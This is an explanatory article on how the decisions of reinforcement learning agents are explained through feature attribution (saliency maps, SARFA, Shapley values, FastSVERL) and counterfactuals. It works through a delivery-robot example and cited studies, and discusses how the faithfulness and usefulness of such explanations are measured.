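# Counterfactual and feature-attribution explanations of agent decisions, and how their quality is measured

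## What it means to explain an agent's decision

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation to collect as much reward as possible. Researchers have trained agents this way to play Go, StarCraft II and Atari games and to control robots, and developers now use the same techniques on language models. What the agent has learned is usually stored in a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable weights, and nobody can tell why the agent made a decision by reading the weights. The field of explainable reinforcement learning tries to explain these decisions. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviews more than 250 papers in the field.

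Much of this work offers one of two kinds of explanation. Feature attribution scores each part of the agent's observation by how much it contributed to the decision. A counterfactual states what would have had to be different for the agent to make another decision, or for the outcome to change. Judging the quality of either kind requires knowing what it is meant to explain and to whom.

### A delivery robot

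Suppose a robot carries parcels across a building. At the start of each trip, it receives three readings: whether the corridor door is open or closed, whether a person is in the corridor, and its battery level. It can either go direct through the corridor or take a detour around it. It takes the detour if the door is closed or a person is in the corridor, and otherwise goes direct, regardless of battery level.

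The *state* is the situation at a given moment. An agent often observes only part of the state, and Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, treats the case where it observes everything relevant as a simplification. This example uses that simplification. The robot's *policy* is the rule that maps what it observes to an action or, in agents that act partly at random, to a probability for each action. The *reward* is the number it receives after each step. Suppose the robot loses 1 point for every minute on the road and gains 10 points on delivery. A *trajectory* is the record of the states, actions and rewards of one whole trip, in order.

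An agent learns to maximise the *return*, the sum of the rewards still to come:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Trips across a building are short, so we set γ to 1. The *action value*, or Q-value, of an action in a state is the expected return if the agent takes that action and then follows its policy.

Suppose the corridor takes two minutes and the detour takes five. If a person is in the corridor, the robot has to wait four minutes on average. If the door is closed, a robot that goes direct spends a minute driving to the door and another driving back, then follows its policy and takes the detour, for a total of seven minutes. Each action's value is 10 minus the average time it takes in minutes.

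| State of the corridor | Go direct | Take the detour |
|---|---|---|
| Door open, nobody inside | 8 | 5 |
| Door open, person inside | 4 | 5 |
| Door closed | 3 | 5 |

In each row, the robot's rule picks the action with the higher value. The example is artificial in that we already know the rule, which we would have to find out for a real agent. Knowing the rule makes the example useful for checking explanations, and we will use it for that later.

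### Five questions about one trip

One morning the door is closed, the corridor is empty and the battery is at 80 per cent. The robot estimates that its return will be 5. It takes the detour, but a cleaning trolley holds it up for four minutes, and the parcel arrives after nine minutes, for a return of 1. People in the building can ask several questions about this trip, and no single answer covers them all.

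The robot took the detour because the door was closed. Of the three readings, only that one met a condition in the rule.

The closed door is one answer to why the robot did not take the direct route, but someone who asks may want to know how good that route was. The answer is then that the direct route was worth 3 and the detour 5. Whether the robot decided by comparing these values depends on how it was trained. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) distinguishes value-based agents, which estimate the value of each action and take the action with the highest value, from policy-based agents, whose training adjusts the policy directly. A value-based robot decides by comparing 3 with 5. For a policy-based robot, the comparison may be only what Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, classes as a justification, which gives a reason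 why the decision was good but need not describe how it was made.

The parcel took nine minutes because of the trolley. The closed door also contributed, since it made the robot take a detour, but people wouldn't accept "the door was closed" as the reason for a nine-minute trip when the detour normally takes five.

The robot predicted a return of 5 because the detour took five minutes on its training trips. The trolley accounts for most of the delay, but it isn't part of the explanation for the prediction because the robot had no reading of it when it made the estimate.

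Explaining why the robot behaves like this in general requires describing its reward and training, because no single trip shows the reason. Its makers deduct a point for each minute, and over many trips, closed doors and people in the corridor added more minutes than the detour did.

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) formally distinguishes between explaining an agent's behaviour (which action it takes), the outcomes of that behaviour, and predictions of those outcomes. It illustrates the differences with a self-driving car that follows road signs. At the first junction, the sign points right and the car turns right, but turning left would have led to the destination by a route of equal length. The sign therefore explains the turn but not how far the car travelled. The signs also show the distance to the destination.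 The car does not use these distances to steer, but an onlooker predicting the length of the trip would rely on them almost entirely.

People have made mistakes by neglecting this distinction. Beechey and colleagues complain that earlier studies often left it unclear which of the three they were explaining. An earlier paper by the same three authors, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), showed that applying one popular attribution technique to an agent's value estimates yields scores that have no relation to how the agent performs or behaves. The scores explain only the estimates, so a reader who took them for the reasons behind an action would be mistaken even if they were calculated correctly.

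The field is least well equipped to answer the fifth question, about general behaviour. In *BXRL*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) pooled three earlier surveys and sorted the papers by what each method explains. They counted 192 on the policy as a whole, 105 on single actions, 17 on the learning process, 11 on trajectories and 3 on the agent's objective. They report that none of the methods lets a user name a recurring pattern and ask for an explanation of it. Their example is a music recommender that works well except that it plays *The Final Countdown* in answer to one query in ten. Explaining a single action doesn't help, because any one playing of the song is unremarkable, and an explanation of the whole policy is too broad, because most of what the recommender does is fine. They propose expressing the pattern as a number computed from the policy, then asking why that number is high.

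### Agents and classifiers

Many current explanation methods were first developed for classifiers, programs that sort inputs into groups, such as photographs into cats and dogs. In *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022) argue that categories of explanation made for such models fit agents badly, because an agent interacts with an environment to maximise reward, while the older methods deal with prediction from data.

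Explaining an agent's decision differs from explaining a classifier's output because an agent's action has later effects. When the robot turns into the detour, it loses a point a minute for five minutes before it collects the 10. The first minute alone gives no reason to choose the detour. A complete explanation of a decision may therefore have to mention things that had not yet happened when the agent made it, or at least the agent's estimates of them. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly notes that supervised learning, the kind that produces classifiers, typically concerns single predictions, while reinforcement learning concerns a sequence of interactions.

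An agent's decision also usually comes without a label giving the correct choice. If a photograph is labelled "cat" and a classifier outputs "dog", the classifier has made a mistake, and one can ask why. The robot's morning has no such label to show that "detour" was the correct choice. The outcome of the trip is a poor guide to whether the decision was right. The trolley morning earned 1 point, well below average, but the decision was still right given the information the robot had. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) notes the general problem that the same policy may succeed on one run and fail on the next when the environment involves chance. So a person who asks "why did the agent make this mistake?" first has to establish that it was a mistake.

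The third difference is that the agent's choices affect what it observes afterwards. A classifier receives the same next photograph whether or not it gets the current one right, but the robot that takes the detour sees nothing more of the corridor on that trip. This can matter over months of training. Suppose the first few people the robot met in the corridor were unusually slow walkers. It learns that people in the corridor delay it a lot, starts to avoid them, and so stops collecting the trips that would have corrected the estimate. Its present behaviour then results from bad luck in the first week, which today's readings alone cannot reveal.

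Classifier methods are still useful for agents. At any one moment, a policy is a function from an observation to an action, so one can ask which parts of the observation mattered, as one would with a photograph given to a classifier. But this addresses only the first of the five questions, and perhaps the second.

### Contrast, selection and intervention

In a review that draws on philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, Miller asks what people want when they ask for an explanation. He criticizes most explainable AI researchers for relying on their own intuitions about what a good explanation is.

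Miller's best-known conclusion is that why-questions are contrastive, meaning that people ask why P happened rather than Q, even if they leave Q unsaid. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, Miller calls P the *fact* and Q the *foil*. His example is the question "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The answer "because she was hot" is good if the foil is leaving the door closed, but bad if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot is equally a reason to do either.

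The same thing happens with the robot. The closed door explains why it took the detour rather than the direct route, but not why it took the detour rather than waiting by the door until somebody opened it, because a closed door is also a good reason to wait. The robot did not wait because its makers gave it only two actions, and waiting is not one of them. Feature scores for the three readings could be correct and still not answer the second question.

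Miller distinguishes between the foil and the counterfactual, which are easy to confuse. The foil is an alternative to the thing explained (here, the direct route), while the counterfactual is an alternative to its cause (here, an open door). A good contrastive answer combines the two, as in "If the door had been open, the robot would have taken the direct route."

Miller's second conclusion is that people accept, and even prefer, an explanation that gives only some of the causes. The full set of causes of the detour includes the closed door, a charged battery, working motors, the reward scheme, and every training trip that affected the policy. Rachum and colleagues give the example of a man who asks why his barn burned down and is told that there was oxygen in it, which is true but doesn't help him. The foil largely determines which causes to select, because an explanation need only mention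 what differs between the fact and the foil. Oxygen doesn't explain why this barn burned and others didn't, since the others had oxygen too. Miller thinks this helps engineers, because finding the difference between two cases is often easier than finding every cause of one. It also means, he argues, that a program that extracts a chain of causes and displays it has not yet given anybody an explanation, and that the extraction is often the easier part.

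Miller's evidence is about how people explain things to one another. He infers that people will expect the same of machines, citing the argument that people attribute human-like traits to artificial agents. Van Bouwel and Weber, two philosophers he reviews, disagree that every why-question has a foil. They hold that people also ask about plain facts, usually out of curiosity, and that such questions call for an unbroken chain of causes, whereas contrastive questions come up when something unexpected has happened. This distinction seems to apply to agents as well. A visitor who is surprised to see the robot turn away from the corridor wants the contrast, while an engineer auditing the policy before it goes into a hospital may well want the whole chain.

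Both kinds of question are about causes, and the standard way to find causes is *intervention*, which means setting one thing to a chosen value, letting the rest of the system respond, and seeing what changes. Imagine a quieter building where the corridor is open and empty all day, the caretakers lock it every evening, and the robot's battery is low every evening but never earlier. Low battery and detours go together on every trip, so nobody could tell from even a year of logs whether the battery or the locked door causes the detours. If somebody puts in a fresh battery one evening and leaves the door locked, the robot still takes the detour. If somebody instead unlocks the door and the corridor is empty, the robot goes direct despite its low battery, which shows that the locked door was causing the detours.

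A counterfactual explanation has to specify what is being intervened on. An engineer can unlock the real door, but people may then start to walk through the corridor, which changes the second reading as well. She can instead leave the door locked and overwrite its reading before it reaches the policy. This isolates that one input but may produce a combination of readings that never occurs in practice. She can also override the action, send the robot by the direct route, and watch what happens to the parcel. She learns about the decision from the first two interventions, in slightly different senses, and about its consequences from the third.

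### Faithfulness and usefulness

Accuracy and usefulness are separate qualities in an explanation of a decision. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Puiutta and Veith, 2020) defines interpretability as the ability to extract or generate explanations of a model's decisions and to present them in a way that non-expert users understand, so that those users can eventually predict what the model will do. The definition does not require the explanations to be accurate, though it is hard to see the point of extracting inaccurate ones. With that requirement added, the definition sets the standard that an explanation should be both accurate and understandable.

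*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation describes the way the agent decides. *Usefulness* is how much it improves a person's ability to predict, diagnose or decide. Understanding an explanation isn't enough to make it useful, because a person can understand it without getting better at any of these tasks.

An explanation can be faithful without being useful to the person who needs it, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a robot controlled by a neural network takes a detour, and its makers explain why by printing every weight and the full calculation from sensor readings to action. The printout is completely faithful because it is accurate and leaves nothing out, but it doesn't help a caretaker decide whether to prop a door open.

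Now suppose they say instead, "It takes the detour when its battery is low." This explanation is short and clear, but false. In the quieter building, a person who believes it will still predict every trip correctly, because the corridor is open and empty until the caretakers lock it and the battery is low only after that. The explanation so passes the test of prediction with which Puiutta and Veith end their definition. It fails once somebody buys a better battery or the caretaker charges the robot at lunchtime to prevent its detours. Prediction under familiar conditions is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is true, much weaker than prediction after an intervention.

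The two standards sometimes conflict. Miller observes that if an explanation is meant to win a person's trust, a less likely but convincing explanation may work better than the true cause. His point is descriptive, but it shows why users' satisfaction with an explanation is not a sign that it is faithful.

Researchers therefore measure an explanation's faithfulness separately from whether people understand it. Cheng and colleagues describe faithfulness tests in which an experimenter removes the features that an explanation marks as critical and checks whether the agent's performance drops. They also describe surveys and questionnaires that gauge people's understanding. This second kind of evaluation has received less attention than it should. Puiutta and Veith found that only five of the thirteen methods they selected for their literature survey came with any evaluation of user satisfaction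 or utility, and only three of those five offered contrastive explanations.

### Explanation capacity

Here, *explanation capacity* means how far a given method can explain an agent's decisions to a given audience, as shown by stated tests. This is a working definition, as the term has no standard one. Neighbouring terms are hardly better defined. Qing and colleagues find neither standard criteria nor a clear consensus on what explainable reinforcement learning is or how to evaluate it. Saulières reports that researchers do not agree even on how to classify the methods.

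The definition is deliberately relative because a score for the agent alone would have no definite meaning, as changing one element at a time shows. This makes it less simple than giving each agent a score and ranking the agents.

If the robot's makers retrain it on camera images instead of the three readings, it may go on making exactly the same trips. But the same attribution method now has to score thousands of pixels instead of three named readings, and a patch of bright pixels near the door handle is much harder to interpret than "door: closed".

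Different methods can also give different explanations of the original robot's detour, and on the trolley morning both of the following are true. A feature attribution that gives the door reading all the credit for the detour shows an engineer where to look. She learns what to do about the detour from the counterfactual that the robot would have gone direct had the door been open.

Whether an explanation succeeds depends just as much on the question being asked. The counterfactual about the open door fully explains why the robot did not take the direct route, but it does not explain why the parcel was late, even though the robot and the method are the same in both cases.

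How useful an explanation is also depends on its audience. The action values 3 and 5 are informative to an engineer, who can check them against the logs, but a caretaker can't use them without knowing that one point represents one minute. Miller argues that the experts who know a decision-making model best are badly placed to judge how useful its explanations are to lay people, so the engineers' judgment cannot replace the caretaker's. Audiences can also differ in what they want explained. Puiutta and Veith cite a study by van der Waa and colleagues in which users tended to prefer explanations of the policy to explanations of single actions.

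The claim "this agent is 80 per cent explainable" is incomplete. A more complete claim would be that, after reading counterfactual explanations of ten trips, caretakers correctly predicted the robot's route in eight out of ten new situations, including some in which the experimenters had changed the battery. Because caretakers can guess right for the wrong reasons, experimenters would still need to test the explanations' faithfulness by intervening on the robot itself.

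## Feature attribution, or scoring the parts of an observation

A feature attribution scores the parts of an observation with respect to a number the agent produces, such as the probability of an action or an estimate of the return. The delivery robot's observation has only three parts, but an agent that plays Atari games from the screen observes thousands of pixels, and their scores form a heat map over the picture, called a *saliency map*. Methods differ in which number they explain and, more problematically, in how they define the absence of a part of the observation.

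### Gradients

The cheapest method uses a derivative. If f(x) is the output and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, the score of that pixel is

Sᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

The score of pixel i is the rate at which the output changes when that pixel gets slightly brighter and the others stay the same. Software for training neural networks already computes derivatives of this kind, so it can score all the pixels in one pass. Researchers often call the result Jacobian saliency, after the Jacobian, a table of derivatives.

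In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) say that gradients are efficient and have a clear meaning, but they found the resulting maps of game-playing agents generally poor. They attribute this to the fact that following the gradient tends to lead away from realistic images. For example, the ball in Pong can be higher or lower on the screen, but no real frame has a ball with one slightly brighter pixel.

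A derivative also describes only very small changes. Suppose the robot's door sensor gives a number from 0 (open) to 1 (closed), and the robot takes the detour whenever the number is above 0.5. When the door is closed, a reading of 0.99 instead of 1 still leads to the detour, so the derivative is zero. The door therefore gets a score of zero, even though opening it would reverse the decision.

### Blurring a patch and rerunning the policy

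Greydanus and colleagues replaced the derivative with a small experiment. Their agents used a network with two outputs, a policy (the *actor*) and an estimate of the return (the *critic*). At each step the network received one grey frame of 80 by 80 pixels and combined it with a memory of earlier frames. To score the region around pixel (i, j) in the current frame, they did the following:

1. Make a blurred copy A of the frame I.
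2. Mix the two into a new frame, I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M, pixel by pixel. M is a mask of weights that is largest at (i, j) and falls away around it in a bell curve, so the new frame is blurry near (i, j) and sharp elsewhere.
3. Run the network on I′, leaving all the earlier frames as they were.
4. Record half the squared change in the output.

For the actor, the score is

S(i, j) = ½ ‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²

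where u stands for the *logits*, the raw scores that the last step of the network converts into action probabilities. The double bars mean that one takes the difference for each action, squares it and adds up the squares. For the critic, the score is half the squared change in the estimated return. Blurring around every fifth pixel takes 256 reruns per frame instead of 6,400, and interpolation fills in the rest of the map.

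Suppose an agent has three actions with logits 2, 1 and 0. If blurring the ball changes them to 1, 1.5 and 0, the region around the ball scores ½(1 + 0.25 + 0) = 0.625. If blurring the points display changes only the last logit, to 0.1, that region scores 0.005.

The score is still related to a gradient, because it approximates the squared slope of the output in the direction of the blur. The effect of moving in that direction is easy to picture, since blurring gives the agent less information about where things are.

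The maps changed what the researchers believed about their agents. Their Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95 per cent of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. From watching it play, they had thought that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. But as the ball approached, the map highlighted almost nothing except the agent's own paddle. They concluded that the agent had overfitted to this opponent, learning a precise series of actions that works because the game is deterministic. In Space Invaders, the actor's map highlighted a particular alien before the agent shot at it, which suggested that the agent was aiming rather than firing indiscriminately.

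The scores don't fully support the Pong conclusion, because the experiment blurs only the current frame and the network remembers earlier ones. A low score for the ball therefore shows that this frame's view of the ball added little to what the network already had. The score would be low if the agent were replaying a fixed routine, but also if it had tracked the ball closely until a moment before. The researchers acknowledge that memory matters and describe their experiments on it as preliminary. Sending the ball along an unexpected path would distinguish these two possibilities better than another map would.

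Other methods follow the same procedure but alter the patch differently. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) compares four of them, including one that covers the patch completely and another, RISE, that uses many randomly generated masks.

One weakness of the blur score is that it measures changes in logits. Adding 1 to every logit leaves the action probabilities unchanged, but with six actions it produces a score of 3, far more than the ball received above. The score also combines the changes across all actions, so it cannot show whether a region mattered for the action the agent took.

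### SARFA and the reasons for one move

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the second problem with a chess position. The program Stockfish, playing White, moves a bishop to b6, where it traps a black rook and the black queen. The move works because a knight protects the bishop. White's queen is not involved.

To score a piece, one takes it off the board and asks the program to evaluate its moves again. This is a kind of *object saliency*, which scores whole objects that a person can name instead of pixels. A simple formula, which Puri and colleagues credit to work by Iyer and others from 2018, is the drop in the value of the chosen move:

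S = Q(s, â) − Q(s′, â)

Here â is the chosen move, s is the real position and s′ is the position without the piece. This formula gives White's queen a high score because losing a queen makes every move worse. Measuring the change in the whole policy causes a different error. Removing Black's pawn on c6 makes moving the bishop to b4 a better move, so the policy changes and the pawn gets a high score, even though it doesn't affect how good the move to b6 is.

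Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), is meant to exclude both pieces. *Specificity* requires a feature to score highly only if removing it hurts the chosen action more than it hurts the others. To measure this, SARFA converts the action values into shares that add up to 1 and takes the fall in the share of the chosen action:

P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σ exp Q(s, a)

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

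*Relevance* requires a low score if removing the feature mainly changes the values of other actions. SARFA leaves out the chosen action, computes shares for the remaining ones, and measures how far these shares move with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. It converts D into a similarity K = 1/(1 + D), which is 1 if nothing moved and approaches 0 as the difference grows. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two quantities, which is low if either of them is low:

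S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

The following values are invented, with only three legal moves, to show the arithmetic.

| Piece removed | Value of b6 | Value of b4 | Value of a third move | Drop in value of b6 | SARFA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | 1 | – | – |
| White queen | 0 | −2 | −2 | 3 | 0 |
| White knight | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.77 |
| Black pawn on c6 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.45 |

The plain drop in value does not distinguish the queen from the knight. SARFA does, because removing the queen lowers all three values equally and leaves the shares unchanged. It works less well for the pawn, because the share of b6 falls from 0.79 to 0.47 when the value of b4 rises to match it. The relevance term reduces the pawn's score only slightly from the 0.48 it would have been without that term. With two other moves of equal value at the start, K cannot fall below about 0.59. A real position has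 more moves, so K can fall further and reduce the score more, but the formula does not guarantee that an irrelevant piece scores close to zero.

The pawn's irrelevance is also debatable. The pawn doesn't help explain why b6 is a good move, but it does help explain why Stockfish played b6 rather than b4, since the two moves would be equally good without it. The relevance condition in effect assumes that nobody is asking that contrastive question.

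Puri and colleagues asked three strong players to mark the important pieces in 100 chess puzzles. They chose the harmonic mean partly because it matched these marks better than the average, the geometric mean or the minimum did. Skilled players also solved more puzzles with SARFA's maps than with no map. Both results concern what people find important in a position, which may differ from what Stockfish depended on.

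### Sharing credit with Shapley values

Hiding one feature at a time fails when either of two features is enough to produce the same decision. Suppose the robot takes the detour if the corridor door is closed or a person is in the corridor, and both are true. Changing either reading alone doesn't change the decision, so both features score zero, although together they are the whole reason for the detour.

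The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in game theory in 1953, handles such cases by trying every combination. It treats the features as players in a cooperative game. A *characteristic function* v gives the result v(C) that each group of players C would achieve without the rest. If the players join one after another, each adds something to the result, possibly a negative amount, and how much depends on who is already there. A player's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which the players could join. For player i out of n, this comes to

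φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

where the sum runs over all groups C that do not include i, |C| is the size of the group, and the factor in the first brackets is the share of orders in which exactly the members of C come before i.

For the robot, let v be 1 if the known readings are enough to produce the detour and 0 otherwise. Either of the two readings is enough by itself, so the first to be added raises v from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets a score of ½, and the battery gets 0.

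Beechey and colleagues give the example of a 100-seat parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties together have a majority and no party has one alone, so each has a Shapley value of ⅓, including the party with 2 seats.

The main argument for Shapley values is that they are the only way to share credit that satisfies four conditions. The scores must add up to the difference between the result with all the players and the result with none (efficiency). Players who always contribute the same must get the same score (symmetry), and a player who never contributes anything must get zero (nullity). If one combines two games, the scores must combine in the same way (linearity). These conditions determine how to divide v among the players but not what v should be, and for an agent, the choice of v determines what the scores describe.

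### Three games for one agent

Before 2023, researchers usually applied SHAP, a popular Python package for computing Shapley values, to either an agent's policy or its value function. Using the value function to find out which features help the agent do well is the mistake described in the previous section. It is an easy mistake to make because the value function estimates how well the agent will do. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* uses a small grid to show how it arises.

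The grid is two squares wide and three high. The agent starts in one of the two bottom squares, loses a point for each move and gains 10 points when it reaches the top row. It always moves north, which is the best move everywhere, so it earns 8 points from the bottom row and 9 from the middle row. It observes only its coordinates, x and y.

When the agent is in the bottom left square, an observer who knows neither coordinate predicts a return of 8.5, the average over the four squares in which the agent makes moves. Learning that the agent is in the bottom row lowers the prediction to 8, and learning x changes nothing. The Shapley value of y is therefore −0.5, and that of x is 0. But an agent that could not see y would still move north and earn 8. The −0.5 correctly describes how knowing y changes the observer's prediction, but it does not describe the agent's behavior or performance.

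A value function estimates the return of an agent that continues to see every feature. Removing a feature in this calculation hides it only from whoever is predicting the return. The agent's action stays fixed, so the calculation leaves out any change in return that might occur if the agent lost the feature and acted differently.

Feature attribution can also give a score of 0 to features that matter. An agent playing Tic-Tac-Toe perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so every position has a value of 0 and every square gets a score of 0. This includes positions where the opponent has two in a row and the agent must block, even though an agent that missed those two marks would probably lose.

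Beechey and colleagues define three games, each with its own characteristic function v(C), where C is a set of features. In the behaviour game, v(C) is the probability that the agent would choose a given action in state s if it knew only the features in C. They compute it by averaging the policy over all the states that agree with s on those features, weighting each state by how often the agent visits it. In the outcome game, v(C) is the expected return if the agent acts on only the features in C whenever it is in s, and on all the features in every other state. In the prediction game, v(C) is the estimated return, averaged over the same matching states as in the behaviour game.

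Another of their grids shows how much the three can differ. State 2 is east of state 1, and states 3, 4 and the goal lie in a line north of state 2. The rewards are the same as before. The agent starts in state 1 or 2 with equal probability, and it moves east from state 1 and north from the other states. Over many runs, it makes one seventh of its moves in state 1 and two sevenths in each of the other three. The table gives the three characteristic functions for state 1 and the resulting scores.

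| Known features | Behaviour: probability of going east | Outcome: expected return | Prediction: estimated return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.14 | 0 | 7.71 |
| y only | 0.33 | 4 | 6.67 |
| x only | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Both | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| **Score of x** | 0.76 | 4 | −1.19 |
| **Score of y** | 0.10 | 2 | −0.52 |

The probabilities and expected returns are from Beechey and colleagues. The predictions follow from their definition and the returns of 6, 7, 8 and 9 that the agent earns from the four states. In state 1, an agent that observes neither coordinate goes east only one time in seven. It loses a point with every move and stays where it is when a move fails, so it needs seven moves on average to reach state 2, from which it earns 7. Its expected return is therefore 0. If it observes only y, it can't tell state 1 from state 2, so it goes east one time in three, needs three moves on average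 and has an expected return of 4.

The coordinate x matters eight times as much as y by the behaviour scores, but only twice as much by the outcome scores. Both prediction scores are negative because each coordinate is evidence that the agent is far from the goal. All six scores are correct, but a person who read the prediction scores as reasons for the agent's success would wrongly conclude that it would do better without its coordinates. Without them, the agent could hardly leave the first square.

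Outcome scores can be negative too. In state 2, y scores about −0.17. An agent that knows only that it is in the bottom row is more likely to go east, which is right in state 1 but a wasted move in state 2.

One could work this out without Shapley values in such small grids. Minesweeper on a four-by-four board with two mines, which has about 175,000 states, is harder to reason about. In one position, most of the open squares helped locate the first mine, but the second could be located only from the number on one square, which received by far the highest outcome score.

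Beechey and colleagues prove that a feature's behaviour scores always average to exactly zero over all the states the agent visits, weighted by how often it visits them. The same is true of prediction scores, so a user can't learn which features matter to the agent in general by averaging them this way. Outcome scores do not always average to zero. The 2023 paper also defines a global outcome score, which hides a feature in every state instead of just one. On a very similar grid, this score was 1.43 for x and 0.64 for y.

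The authors also warn that a score shows how much a feature contributed but not why, and that people will supply the reasons themselves. They did this themselves in the 2023 paper, where they explained in some detail why one of a taxi's coordinates mattered more than the other. In 2025 they reported that they had accidentally swapped the two sets of scores, so they had been explaining the wrong numbers.

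### What it means to remove a feature

Every method except the gradient compares the agent's output when a feature is present to its output when the feature is removed. But a policy needs a complete observation, so something must always replace the removed feature.

Covering part of an image with a grey square removes what was there, but it also adds new edges and a new colour. Greydanus and colleagues note that a grey square might make a classifier more confident that an image shows an elephant. They chose blurring to add as little as possible. But blurring doesn't change the middle of a large area of one colour, so the middle scores zero even if the agent relies on its colour.

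A simpler method replaces the missing feature with a fixed baseline value. Suppose an engineer records an open door as 0 and a closed door as 1, and also uses 0 for a missing reading. The open door can then never get credit for a direct trip, because replacing 0 with 0 changes nothing, though the closed door can still get credit for a detour. A special code for "unknown" avoids this, but Beechey and colleagues point out that an agent that never saw the code in training will not have learned to treat it as a missing value. They also consider training a new agent without the feature. That agent may fail to learn, and if the original agent was not optimal, the new one's behavior may have little to do with the original's.

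The remaining option is to average over the values that the missing feature could have had. The two common ways of doing this can give very different answers. For example, in the quieter building from the previous section, the door is locked and the battery is low every evening and at no other time. Suppose a quarter of the trips are in the evening, and somebody wants an explanation of an evening detour.

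*Conditional* averaging uses only states that the robot actually meets and that match what is known. With nothing known, the probability of a detour is 0.25. Learning that the door is closed raises it to 1. Learning that the battery is low also raises it to 1, because in this building a low battery always comes with a locked door. The two readings therefore each receive half of the 0.75 increase, or 0.375.

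*Marginal* averaging, which SHAP uses, draws the missing readings from all trips, whatever the known readings are. If only the low battery is known, the door is still open in three quarters of the draws, and the probability of a detour stays at 0.25. The door now gets a score of 0.75 and the battery gets 0.

The marginal scores match the robot's rule, while the conditional scores credit a reading that the rule ignores. Beechey and colleagues get a similar result for their car that steers by the direction on road signs and ignores the distance. With conditional averaging, direction and distance each score 0.25 for the right turn at the first junction, because on this route either one is enough to predict which way the car will go.

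They nevertheless prefer conditional averaging, because marginal averaging can create impossible states. Marginal averaging gives the battery a score of 0 only by considering what the robot would do with a low battery and an open door, which never occur together in that building. The example gives a sensible answer only because the robot's rule is known. A neural network trained in that building would never have received a reward in such a state, so its output there could be almost anything, and the scores would depend on that output. The problem is worse with larger observations. For example, combining half of one Tic-Tac-Toe position with half of another may give five crosses and one nought, which no game can produce. They argue that a change in behaviour can't be interpreted if the policy is responding to an impossible state. They also think the main advantage of marginal averaging, a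 score of zero for unused features, matters less than it seems, because trained networks tend to use every feature at least a little.

The right method depends on the purpose. Conditional scores describe what a feature reveals about the agent's action, given the situations the agent normally meets, while marginal scores describe what the policy's calculation depends on, provided its outputs for unfamiliar inputs are meaningful. An engineer who wants to change the robot's behaviour needs marginal scores, as does anyone testing whether an explanation is faithful to how the agent decides. Beechey and colleagues leave the choice to the user and insist that the user understand the assumption behind it, but few people who receive only a bar chart of scores will know that there was a choice.

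### Computing the scores for larger agents

Exact Shapley values require v(C) for every group of features, and n features form 2ⁿ groups. Each v(C) is an average over states. A single explanation for the small Minesweeper board, with 16 features and about 175,000 states, therefore involves up to 11 billion terms. Exact computation is infeasible for the 6,400 pixels of an Atari frame.

*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* introduces FastSVERL, which trains neural networks to estimate the scores. It uses two networks for behaviour, one of which, the *characteristic model*, estimates v(C). In training, this model receives states the agent has visited, with a random selection of features replaced by a code for "missing", and predicts the probability of the agent's action. It cannot always be right, because states that look the same with those features hidden may lead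 to different actions. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average probability over those states, which is exactly the conditional v(C). The code for "missing" is harmless here because this network, unlike the agent, was trained on inputs containing it.

The *Shapley model* then estimates the scores themselves. For a random group C, the scores of the features in C should add up to about v(C) − v(∅), the difference between knowing those features and knowing none. Training minimises the squared error

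[ v(C) − v(∅) − Σ φᵢ ]²

averaged over states, actions and groups, where the sum covers the features in C. If the groups appear with the right frequencies and the scores add up to the correct total, the scores that minimise this error are the Shapley values. The method enforces the total afterwards by sharing out any remaining difference equally. Once trained, the model explains a decision in a single pass.

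Explaining outcomes is harder, because every combination of a state and a group of hidden features defines an agent that behaves slightly differently and has its own expected return. With n features, handling each case separately would require solving 2ⁿ reinforcement learning problems for every state. FastSVERL instead trains one value network that takes the state to be explained and the group of known features as additional inputs.

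The researchers first tested the method on a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, small enough to calculate the exact answers. The estimates of v for behaviour and outcomes, and the outcome scores computed from them, all had a mean squared error below 0.01. A model trained on estimated values of v was less accurate than one trained on exact values, because errors accumulated. Small scores may be unreliable even when the average error is low, since a mean squared error of 0.01 would correspond to a typical deviation of 0.1, which is as large as the whole behaviour score of y in the four-state grid.

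A second experiment used grids with different numbers of dimensions to vary the number of states and features separately. The training needed grew roughly polynomially with the number of states. With the number of states fixed, adding features made little difference, which is encouraging because the exact method's computation grows exponentially with the number of features.

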